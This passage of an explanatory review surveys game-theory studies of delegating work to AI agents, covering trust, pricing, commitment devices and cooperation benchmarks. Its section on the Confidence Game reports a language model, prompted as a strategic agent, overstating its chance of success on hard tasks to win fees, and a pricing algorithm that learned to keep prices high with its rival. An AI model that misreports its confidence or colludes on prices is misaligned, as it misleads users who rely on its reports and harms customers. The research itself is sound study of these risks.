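Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agent an unambiguous goal. Their participants bargained in groups of three over coloured chips, which were worth a different amount of money to each player. A player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. The game ended after nine turns. Each participant played one game with access to the Advisor, one with the Coach and one with the Delegate. Only the Delegate made moves itself. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

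In an earlier experiment, people without AI achieved about 54 per cent of the largest possible gain. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved about 8 percentage points more, those with the Coach 3 points more, and those with the Advisor less than 1 point more. Only the difference for the Delegate was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant at the usual level after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons. Participants still preferred the Advisor, which let them keep control.

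About half of the advantage went to players who did not use the Delegate on their turn, because the agents proposed swaps that were good for both sides. An agent pursuing its own principal's gain can therefore benefit other players too. But the players exchanged chips as soon as they agreed, so no agent could accept the other side's chips and then keep its own. The experiment shows that agents can find good trades, but the retailer and the manufacturer need more than that.

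Cooperation between agents can also hurt people outside the game, as when two sellers both keep their prices high and their customers pay more. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants play firms selling the same product. Each firm set a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper one if its price was at most 4. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120. If one charged 3 and the other 4, the cheaper firm earned 180 and the other earned nothing. After every round there was a 95 per cent chance of another.

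Participants could use a Q-learning algorithm (one that learns from payoffs by trial and error) that had trained against other algorithms before the experiment. It charged 4 as long as both firms did. If the other firm undercut it, it charged 1, and returned to 4 after a round in which both had charged 1. A firm that undercuts it earns 180 and then 30 in the punishment round, for a total of 210, compared with 240 for charging 4 in both rounds.

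In one condition, participants who adopted the algorithm let it set all their prices until the game ended. In another, it only recommended a price. Between 45 and 86 per cent adopted it, depending on the condition and the game, and adoption was higher when participants could override it. But over five games adoption fell, and participants overrode the recommendations and undercut the algorithm's prices. By the last game, prices in both conditions were lower than among firms that had no algorithm.

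The algorithm had learned in training to keep prices high together with its rival, but the principals undid this. Their profits fell and their customers paid less, so an experiment that counts every broken agreement as a failure would get this case wrong. Normann and colleagues told participants that the algorithm could raise profits, so a simple lack of information does not explain why the participants abandoned it.

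### Training the preference into the agent

A principal can also change an agent's preferences before giving it any instructions. Lu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They worked out the best strategies in economic games for two kinds of player and trained a separate copy of the model on the strategies and reasoning of each. The first kind cares only about its own payoff. The second, which economists call *homo moralis*, also considers what would happen if the other player acted the same way.

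In the form that the economists Alger and Weibull gave it in 2013, this moral player values a strategy x against an opponent who plays y as

(1 − κ) × payoff(x, y) + κ × payoff(x, x)

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and an opponent who cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3 at any κ. Defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, so the player cooperates if κ is more than one half. Such a player differs from an altruist, because it doesn't care about the other's points as such.

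Lu and colleagues tested the models in games including the sequential prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The original GPT-4o cooperated more than a self-interested player would and responded little when the payoffs changed. The two fine-tuned versions followed their intended preferences more closely and consistently. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, only the second move clearly distinguishes the two preferences. A selfish second mover always defects, but a selfish first mover should cooperate if it thinks the other player will repay cooperation with a probability above one third, because it gets 3 instead of 1 when that happens. An agent that opens with cooperation could therefore have either preference.

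Lu and colleagues then had the agents set prices as two competing sellers. One prompt nudged them towards keeping prices high, and another stressed competition.

| Agent | Prompt favouring high prices | Prompt favouring competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | highest, close to a monopolist's | somewhat above the competitive level |
| Self-interested version | moderately above the competitive level | at the competitive level |
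| Moral version | lowest of the three, but above the competitive level | well below the competitive level |

Changing the prompt affected the original model's prices most and the moral version's least. If a principal relies on instructions alone, the agent's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how they are worded, while trained preferences are steadier. Saponara and colleagues changed how models played the centipede game by assigning them social preferences in the prompt, but those models still chose to take too often at the late steps.

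The moral version's low prices are odd, however. If both sellers charge the same price, they earn most at the monopoly price, so a seller that asks "what if the other did the same?" should charge more than a selfish one, but the model charged less. It may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes the customers. That is perhaps desirable, but it differs from the formula used to generate its training examples. Training an agent on a preference in simple games does not guarantee that it applies the same preference elsewhere.

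The preference a principal gives an agent also affects how other people treat the agent. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people cooperate with fair agents as they would with a person, but not with selfish or altruistic ones.

### Whose defection is it?

Suppose the retailer's agent takes at step 1 of the running example. The retailer may have wanted this, perhaps because it distrusts the manufacturer. The agent may take at step 1 by default, whatever its instructions. Or the retailer may have wanted the agent to pass, but the agent misread its instructions. The manufacturer loses the later instalments in each case, but using a different model would help only if the problem is the agent's default, and writing clearer instructions would help only if the agent misread them.

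An experiment could separate these explanations by privately asking the retailer at which step it would take, and then running the same agent many times under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets only the rules of the game. In the second, it also gets the retailer's own written instructions. In the third, it gets the rules of the game and the retailer's plan as an explicit rule, such as "pass at step 1 and take at step 3". The table shows what each explanation predicts for step 1.

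| Explanation | Retailer's private plan | Agent with rules only | Agent with the retailer's words | Agent with the explicit plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's choice | take | either | take | take |
| The agent's default | pass | take | take | pass |
| A misread instruction | pass | pass | take | pass |

An agent that takes even when it is explicitly instructed to pass may not understand the game, like the three models that failed the comprehension test in the centipede experiment, or it may not follow instructions.

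Köbis and colleagues ran several of these checks for the die game. They asked principals what they had intended, separately from observing what the agents did. They also gave people instructions written for a model, and gave models instructions written for people. In the centipede game, this swap would show whether the wording or the model caused a misreading. If most people who read the retailer's instructions would also take at step 1, the retailer wrote something other than what it meant. If only the model takes, the model misread the instructions.

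The retailer's private plan is the weakest part of the design, because a principal who writes "get us a good deal" may never have thought about step 1. Some principals may prefer not to think about it, as in the experiments with the dial, and asking them beforehand would remove the vagueness they were relying on. The experimenter could avoid asking half of the retailers for a plan, show them afterwards how their agent played and let them rewrite the instructions, as Terrucha and colleagues let people reprogram their agents between two games. If a retailer sees that its agent takes at step 1 and leaves the instructions unchanged, the next early defection is the retailer's choice, even though it never asked for one.

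## Is handing work to an AI agent or tool itself a sequential game?

In the experiments so far, an agent played against someone else. The principal first has to hand over the work, which is itself a sequential game. The principal passes control to the agent, the agent acts, and the principal sees a result and decides whether to hand over the next task.

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, assign payoffs to this exchange. A finished task is worth 1.00 to the user. Doing it alone takes effort valued at 0.50 and always works. An AI agent charges a fee of 0.10 whether it succeeds or fails.

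```
User
 |-- does the task alone ............ user  0.50, agent 0
 |
 `-- hands it to the agent
      |-- agent succeeds ............ user  0.90, agent 0.10
      `-- agent fails ............... user -0.10, agent 0.10

The next task starts again at the top.
```

The user should hand over the task if the chance of success is above 60 per cent, because at 60 per cent the expected payoff, 0.6 minus the fee, equals the 0.50 from working alone.

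The user's three payoffs have the same order as the trustor's in the trust game. However, a trustee gains by keeping the money, while this agent earns 0.10 whether its work succeeds or fails. The interaction becomes a trust game if good work lowers the agent's payoff. For example, if careful work succeeds but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.04, and careless work fails but does not lower it, an agent that maximizes only its own payoff will be careless. The user foresees this and works alone, so both miss the outcome in which the user gets 0.90 and the agent 0.06. If the user instead keeps handing over tasks until one fails, careful work is better for the agent as long as the chance of another task is above 40 per cent. If the last task is known in advance, the agent has no reason to take care over it, so the user will not hand it over. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier task, as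 in the centipede game.

### A fixed tool or another player

Whether delegation has a second player who makes a move depends on what does the work. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) defines a tool as a keyword and a function that turns an input text into a list of outputs. A calculator fits this definition. It has no aims, so the user needs no beliefs about its rationality, and the layers of knowledge in Aumann's theorem don't apply. The user only needs to know how likely the output is to be right.

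The user may not know the tool's chance of success but can learn about it by trying the tool. Suppose a tool is equally likely to be right 85 per cent or 15 per cent of the time. On average it succeeds half the time, so with a single task the user should work alone, for an average payoff of 0.50 instead of 0.40. But if the tool succeeds once, the chance that it will succeed again is 74.5 per cent, and each later handover is worth 0.145 more than working alone. The trial gives up 0.10 on average and succeeds half the time, so it is worthwhile if at least two more tasks are coming. The user looks ahead, as in a game, but has no opponent.

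*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. Suppose the retailer's agent consults a freight-comparison service that a haulage company runs on a language model instructed to win business. If the service would recommend different carriers when commissions changed, it is a player with its own principal, even if the retailer's software lists it as a tool. The retailer's agent then needs beliefs about the service's goals, how far ahead it plans and how it expects the retailer to react to a bad recommendation.

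A language model can also count as a tool by this distinction. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, treats an AI's "defection" as a disposition that comes from its training and settings, not an intention. In Hila's model, nature decides whether the AI is reliable, and the user chooses how closely to check its output.

### Whether to check the work

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also assume a fixed AI system, and study the worker who uses it. The worker chooses the probability d of handing a task to the AI and the effort s to spend on checking the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task. The chance of success is

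p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

where p_w and p_a are the chances that the worker and the AI succeed alone, and φ(s) is the chance that the check finds an error.

In the paper's illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The worker alone succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time, at no cost. The employer gains 14 from a success or loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30 per cent of the worker's effort costs. If doing the task alone costs the worker 2.5, the model gives these results.

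| What the worker does | Success | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates and does not check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, with a good eye for errors | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

A worker who is bad at spotting errors does best in the second row, because they would lose more by checking than they would gain. This choice is rational for the worker but leaves the employer worse off than before the AI was introduced.

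The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to d, so the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can change which is better. If the task costs a faster worker only 1 and the other figures stay the same, a slight improvement in spotting errors can move this worker from doing everything alone to delegating everything and checking it. The employer's payoff then drops from 7.2 to 7.0 despite the improvement.

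The conflict of interest in this model is between the worker and the employer, and the AI only adds to the worker's options. Hila expects a similar conflict among users. Checking work takes effort from the user who does it, while everyone benefits if shared information is reliable, so each user is tempted to leave the checking to others. Hila calls this a prisoner's dilemma and argues that users who check may have to stop to keep up. The argument is theoretical, and Hila does not measure how many users behave this way.

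### An agent that reports its own confidence

An agent that earns a fee for every task has a reason to sound confident. In the Confidence Game, by Arghal and colleagues, the agent reports its chance of success on each of two tasks before the user decides whether to hand it over. Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85 per cent chance of success, or hard, with a 15 per cent chance, and only the agent knows which. Able agents draw easy tasks 80 per cent of the time, and less able agents draw them 20 per cent of the time. An honest agent reports its true chance of success, while a strategic one reports whichever figure will earn it more in fees. The user starts with beliefs about the agent's honesty and ability and revises them after each round, but must hand over a task to learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

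Arghal and colleagues prove that a strategic agent does not report honestly in equilibrium. If it did, a high report would always mean an easy task, and the user would attribute any failure to bad luck. The agent would then lose nothing by falsely giving a high report, so it would do so.

The user may still hand over the task. Suppose they think the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and the task equally likely to be easy or hard for it. Even if a strategic agent always reports 85 per cent, two thirds of high reports come from easy tasks. The average chance of success after a high report is then about 62 per cent, just above the 60 per cent the user needs. If the user put the chance of honesty at 30 per cent, the figure would be 56 per cent and they would work alone.

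Now consider a strategic agent with a hard task and a user with the same even beliefs. A high report earns the first fee, but fails 85 per cent of the time, and a failure would cut the user's belief in the agent's honesty to 13 per cent and lose the agent the second fee. A low report earns nothing now and secures the second fee, because the user takes it as a sign of honesty. If the agent puts weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second, it should bluff every time when

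δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ),

that is, when δ is above 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs some of the time, for much the same reason that a selfish B in the running example sometimes passes at step 2. If it never bluffed, a failure would look innocent, and if it always did, a failure would cost it the user's trust.

A user who starts out 90 per cent sure that the agent is honest will still hand over the second task after one failure. This trust makes lying safer, so a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is.

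### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They told it the true chance of success, the user's beliefs about that chance and the weight on each fee, and asked it to work out its expected payoffs before choosing a report. It gave 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of beliefs and weights. The model reported an 85 per cent chance of success on 56 per cent of the hard tasks and on 98 per cent of the easy ones.

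This table shows how often it bluffed on hard tasks, with the theoretical rate in brackets. In the first row, but not the second, the user would still trust it after a failure.

| User's trust | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.25 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives a failure | 55% (100%) | 64% (100%) | 58% (100%) | 75% (100%) |
| Lost after a failure | 57% (57%) | 59% (57%) | 53% (57%) | 69% (100%) |

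The model bluffed more once the first fee mattered enough, as the theory's agent does when its reputation is fragile. But it also did so in the first row, where its reputation was safe. Its stated payoffs help explain this, because they were too pessimistic. They implied only a 68 per cent chance that the user would hand over the task after a high report, when this was certain, and they included less than half of the second fee when it was guaranteed. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, the model chose that report 95 per cent of the time, so it mostly acted consistently on its mistaken beliefs.

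The close match in the second row is partly coincidence. The figures are averages over nine combinations of beliefs. Across these combinations, the theoretical rate ranges from 14 to 93 per cent, but the model's rate stayed between 52 and 62 per cent, so it hardly adjusted its bluffing to how much the user trusted it.

The prompt told the model that it was strategic, that its report need not match the truth and that it should maximise its payoff, so the 56 per cent figure does not measure how often it would mislead a user by default. The bluffing rate ranged from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions of the prompt, and the main results came from the version with the lowest rate. When asked only for a report, the model responded to the weight on the first fee but hardly to its reputation. When also asked how likely the user was to hand over the task, it responded to its reputation but hardly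 to the weight on the first fee. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model and calculated the user's choices instead of observing people.

The model also answered real mathematics questions without being told its chance of success, once on their own and once within the game. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82 per cent and its accuracy 73 per cent. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 29 points to 14, so the model's reports became a poorer guide to which answers to trust. The model behaved as a player here by the criterion of *Discovering Agents*, since its reports changed when their consequences did.

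For the first experiment, the researchers calculated how much a user who took every report at face value would lose because of the bluffing. Averaged over the different beliefs, the loss was 68 per cent of what the user would gain by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how the model reports could recover only 29 per cent of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

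### How much repayment models expect

An agent that hands work to others is in the user's position and needs to estimate how often others repay trust. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured these expectations in 20 models, using a trust game in which the trustor can send up to $10 and the trustee receives three times the amount sent.

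A model saw five past transactions and estimated what fraction the trustee would return next. Five new transactions were then generated at random from that estimate and shown to the model, and the process was repeated 30 times. Because five transactions provide little evidence, the starting figures soon stop mattering and the estimates settle around what the model expected before it saw any.

In experiments between people, trustees return 37.2 per cent of what they receive on average. Sending $10, which is tripled, therefore brings back $11.16. The sender gains little, and loses money if the fraction returned falls below one third. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human distribution. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns, although GPT-5.2 almost always opened with cooperation in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated games. For Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the answers formed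 two separate clusters.

Yan and colleagues call the result a model's "trustworthiness prior", but their prompt asked the model, as a researcher, to predict other players. To connect this with the model's own conduct, they had GPT-4.1, the model that most resembled people, play the trustee. Its expectations predicted its returns slightly better than the human distribution did, with a typical error of 0.119 against 0.127.

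Expectations can also depend on who the partner is, even when the partner has a good record. In *Social Priors* (2026), models played the trustor with $10 to send. After ten exchanges in which the partner had repaid them, models from a training condition labelled antisocial sent $7.30 to a person but only $3.70 to someone described as using an AI assistant. Models from the prosocial condition sent about $8.60 to both.

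### Chains of agents

The retailer's agent may pass the freight booking to a second agent, which calls a third. Each handover repeats the game at the top of this section, with less information. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, note that a supervising agent sees a sub-agent's output, but usually not its reasoning or the material it worked from. They compare this to an employer who cannot see how hard a gold miner works. Under a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the employer's expected profit is 1,000. A bonus of 100 for finding gold makes effort worthwhile for the miner and raises the expected profit to about 1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants money, so a supervisor would need to know what, if anything, motivates a sub-agent in the same way.

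Instructions also lose content as they pass between agents. The orchestrating agent summarises the request and passes on part of it, so "the cheapest carrier that can deliver by Friday" may reach the third agent as "the cheapest carrier". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover loses 3 per cent of the principal's intent, about 14 per cent is lost after five agents and 26 per cent after ten. The 3 per cent is an assumption, and the formula does not account for agents that notice a gap and ask about it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will not ask. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from organisation studies for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny, and warn that a wide zone lets small misunderstandings pass from agent to agent.

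Authority should also shrink at each handover, but this does not happen automatically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only needs to summarise documents and should not inherit permission to change them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes it a rule that authority can shrink along the chain but never grow, and counts breaches of this rule separately from losses caused by an agent's limited view.

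Responsibility is the hardest of the three to follow. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formula that divides it according to how much of the decision each agent passes on. Suppose the retailer's agent hands 80 per cent of a decision to a second agent, which hands half of its share to a third. The second and third agents then bear 40 per cent each. The paper claims that the shares always add up to 100 per cent, but here they add up to 80 because the formula leaves out the 20 per cent that the first agent kept. Any such division also needs a record of who authorised what. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that current standards for granting access handle a single handover well, but that nobody can yet prove which person authorised an action three or four handovers down the chain.

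## Can commitment, reputation or communication make early cooperation safe?

The fixed rules that kept programmed agents from topping up the common pool in the last rounds can be an advantage in the centipede game. Each player wants the other to believe its promise to pass, but would later break it. A player that has delegated its move to a fixed rule to pass, which it can no longer change, cannot break the promise.

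In the fair-end game, A has no reason to believe a mere promise from B to pass at step 6, the last step, because B gets 180 points by taking and 140 by passing. A could rely on the promise if B gave step 6 to a program that always passes, showed A the program and had no way of withdrawing it. But A would still take at step 5, because A gets 150 points by taking and 140 by passing. B would foresee this and take at step 4, and the same reasoning leads back to A taking at step 1. A therefore has to hand over step 5 to such a program as well.

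| Who has bound a move | Result if both want only points | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A takes at step 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Only B, to pass at step 6 | A takes at step 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Only A, to pass at step 5 | A takes at step 1 | 30 | 10 |
| Both | nobody takes | 140 | 140 |

If both agents have committed to pass at their last move, they need no commitment at the first four steps, because passing there leads to 140 points, more than the 30, 60, 90 or 120 they could take. If only A has committed, B will take at step 6 and leave A with 60. A therefore prefers to take 90 at step 3, and cooperation unravels at the earlier steps too.

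B could also solve the problem alone by adding a payment. If B's program passes at step 6 and then gives A 15 points, A ends with 155, more than the 150 at step 5, and B ends with 125, more than the 120 at step 4. Any payment between 10 and 20 points works. In the zero-end version, where passing at step 6 destroys the pot, both players have to commit to a move. A's program passes at step 5, and B's program takes at step 6 and gives A between 30 and 60 of its 180 points.

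The idea that an agent can serve as a commitment goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s, according to *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010). Kalai and colleagues treat an agent with an irreversible instruction as a device that commits its principal. The other player must also know about the instruction. They cite a 1985 argument that unobservable delegation doesn't really change a game's equilibrium, although a later paper disputes this for stricter kinds of equilibrium.

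### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the best response to an agent that always cooperates is to defect, so a commitment is useful only if it depends on what the other player has committed to. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each may hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives. If the other spouse has hired one, doing the same brings 3, and any other choice brings at most 1.

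Such conditions can contradict each other if they refer to the other side's action. If two retailers both advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each device respond to the opponent's device, just as the flexible lawyer responds to the other lawyer's type.

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game with finitely many strategies, some set of such commitment devices can support every outcome that the players could reach together, as long as each gets at least what the other cannot prevent them from getting. In the running example, A can always secure 30 points and B 10, so the equal split qualifies, as does an outcome in which A gets 60 and B 180. Commitment can therefore make cooperation safe, but the theorem does not determine which agreement the players will reach.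 Kalai and colleagues expect that the players would have to talk first to sign the same contract.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had applied the idea to software in 2004. In his version, each player submits a program that reads the other's code and then chooses a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs from which neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect". According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the rule already appears in a paper from 1984. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else against it faces defection, so gets at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

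The rule is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect against each other if a comment in one of them is changed, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Two companies that wrote the same rule independently would almost certainly have this problem.

There are two ways to make the rule more robust. The first is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, although the reasoning looks circular. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses this program as its main example. The second is a program that runs its opponent's program and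 copies its move. To keep two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates with a small probability without running the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that this also works with programs whose code is hard to interpret.

### Why a language model's word is not a commitment

All these programs need to read the other side's strategy before play, and that strategy must be the one that later makes the move. A language model that a company uses through an interface does not by itself meet either condition. Duclaux and colleagues note that the other side may be able to query such a model without seeing its parameters, or may know little more than its model family.

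Seeing the parameters would not help much either. They contain no explicit rule for what the model does at step 6, and its choice also depends on instructions that the principal normally keeps private. The manufacturer could test a copy of the retailer's agent, but it would need those instructions and some assurance that the retailer won't change them after the first batch of chairs. A message from the agent saying "I am committed to paying for the last batch" doesn't prevent the model from making a different move later.

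A practical solution is to let the model negotiate but not control the critical move. The retailer could deposit the last payment with a third party that releases it when the chairs arrive. Both sides can read this fixed rule, and it works whatever model the retailer uses.

Programs can also cooperate without full knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a belief about which program it faced. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain. It also increased cooperation in a simulated population where programs that earned more became more common. None of the players were language models.

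### Four devices for language-model agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms for supporting cooperation, using the same language models. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the one who names the lower price gains at the other's expense. Players moved simultaneously, even in the trust game, and the prompt told each to maximise its own points.

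Without any device, they played each game once. The devices changed this as follows:

- *Repetition:* the same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- *Reputation:* the players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. In a fuller version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- *Mediation:* a player could hand its move to a mediator with a published plan, such as "cooperate for everyone if everyone has delegated, otherwise defect for those who have".
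- *Contracts:* the players could agree on payments that depend on their moves.

The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a contract could, for example, require a player who defects against a cooperator to transfer 2 points to the cooperator. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector would bring 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

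The table shows average payoffs, not cooperation rates, on a scale where 0 is what the players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate. A model can score above 1 if others pay it under a contract, or below 0 if others exploit it.

| Device | All six | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
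| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

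Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these devices can support full cooperation in equilibrium (for reputation, in the version with the fuller record), so theory alone does not explain the large differences between them. Mediation and contracts probably do best because they change what a player gains from defecting now. Under repetition and reputation, a player who defects only risks a later loss, and the agents have to work out how large it is. A game played once is in effect a last round, so mediation and contracts should also work for the last instalment of a chair order. The repetition result does not apply there, because it relies on an 80 per cent chance of another round.

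The devices also need agents that can use them well. GPT-4o did badly with a mediator because it sometimes recognised that delegating was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 0.56 under contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. They also calculated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned most. The average payoff rose to 0.99 or more with repetition, mediation or contracts, and fell to 0.02 without a device. Part of the rise came from weaker players such as GPT-4o dropping out.

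The experimenters' software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan. Two firms would need an institution to do this for them, and setting one up may be harder than getting the agents to agree.

### Reputation and gossip

Reputation did little in this benchmark, and the fuller record made things slightly worse. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, got much better results by letting agents comment on one another. In their donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The agents then change roles and partners, and no pair meets twice, so nobody can repay a donor directly. After each move, the recipient can send a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

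In an open-ended game, such gossip can support cooperation if the next round counts for at least c/b as much as the present one, where c is the gift's cost to the donor and b is its value to the recipient. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 5, the next round must count for at least a fifth as much. These are the shares of rounds in which donors gave when the agents expected the game to continue.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
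|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Each figure is an average of only five runs, and results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied widely from run to run. The contrast with the benchmark may be partly due to differences in the games and models, and to the weight on the future, which was 0.99 per round here. But the content of the messages also seems to matter. When Zhu, Lin and colleagues replaced the comments with a 0 or 1 and did not tell the agents what the digits meant, cooperation fell sharply. A raw record has a similar weakness, because it shows that an agent defected but not whether others should hold the defection against it.

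With most of the models, two attackers who always defected and spread false gossip, praising each other and slandering everyone else, earned less than the ordinary agents. This was because the ordinary agents checked the gossip against their own experience. Zhu, Lin and colleagues still warn that a real gossip system could unfairly exclude someone.

Gossip also did little to sustain cooperation among the reasoning models when the agents knew the number of rounds. These models mostly refused to give with or without it, as backward induction predicts, while some of the chat models kept giving. The reasoning models apparently lacked the small doubt about other players that delays defection in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, or did not act on it.

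### Promises and lessons

Communication is the easiest device to set up, since it needs no institution or record. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four language models play a stag hunt, a game in which joining a common hunt is best if the others join and a safer choice is best if they do not. No agent joined the hunt without communication. When each could send one word before choosing, they joined 96.7 per cent of the time.

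Nobody has a reason to lie in this game, because a player who expects the others to hunt also wants to hunt. The result therefore does not answer the objection that agents can break non-binding promises. Madmoun and Lahlou's other game does test that objection. Four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which they could also pay to punish one another. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally, so a player got back 0.4 of each token they put in. Communication raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent but lowered the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

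With a multiplier of 4, communication raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent and payoffs from 458 to 480. The game had four players, so each contributed token returned one whole token to the player who put it in. Players therefore had nothing to gain by breaking a promise to contribute, although Madmoun and Lahlou present this as a case with higher stakes.

In the early steps of the centipede game, a player may take only because it distrusts the other player, and a promise could help. At step 6, however, a selfish B gains 40 points by breaking its promise, and only a commitment or a payment removes that temptation.

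Madmoun and Lahlou compared communication with a sequence of games that they expected to teach cooperation. Agents played two short prisoner's dilemmas and a three-round public goods game before the final ten-round game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the records, and the next prompts included it. The models themselves did not change. Agents that played the whole sequence earned 27.4 per cent less in the final game than agents that played none of it.

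The course taught the agents to expect defection. One agent defected in round 1 of the ten-round game and gave the earlier prisoner's dilemma as its reason. Madmoun and Lahlou found this "learned pessimism" in 62 per cent of the explanations they coded. When they kept the games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as considering the options carefully, the share fell below 5 per cent and the agents earned more than those without a course. The harm therefore came from the written lessons, not from playing the short games. The agents had applied a conclusion about three-round games to the start of a longer game with different rules.

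### What a player gains or loses by disclosing its plans

A player can reveal selected moves instead of making a promise about the whole game. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (Artemov and Prud'homme, 2026) studies a game in which player A knows nothing about player B's rationality and so judges every option by its worst possible outcome. B knows this and can truthfully disclose some of its future moves, which it must then play.

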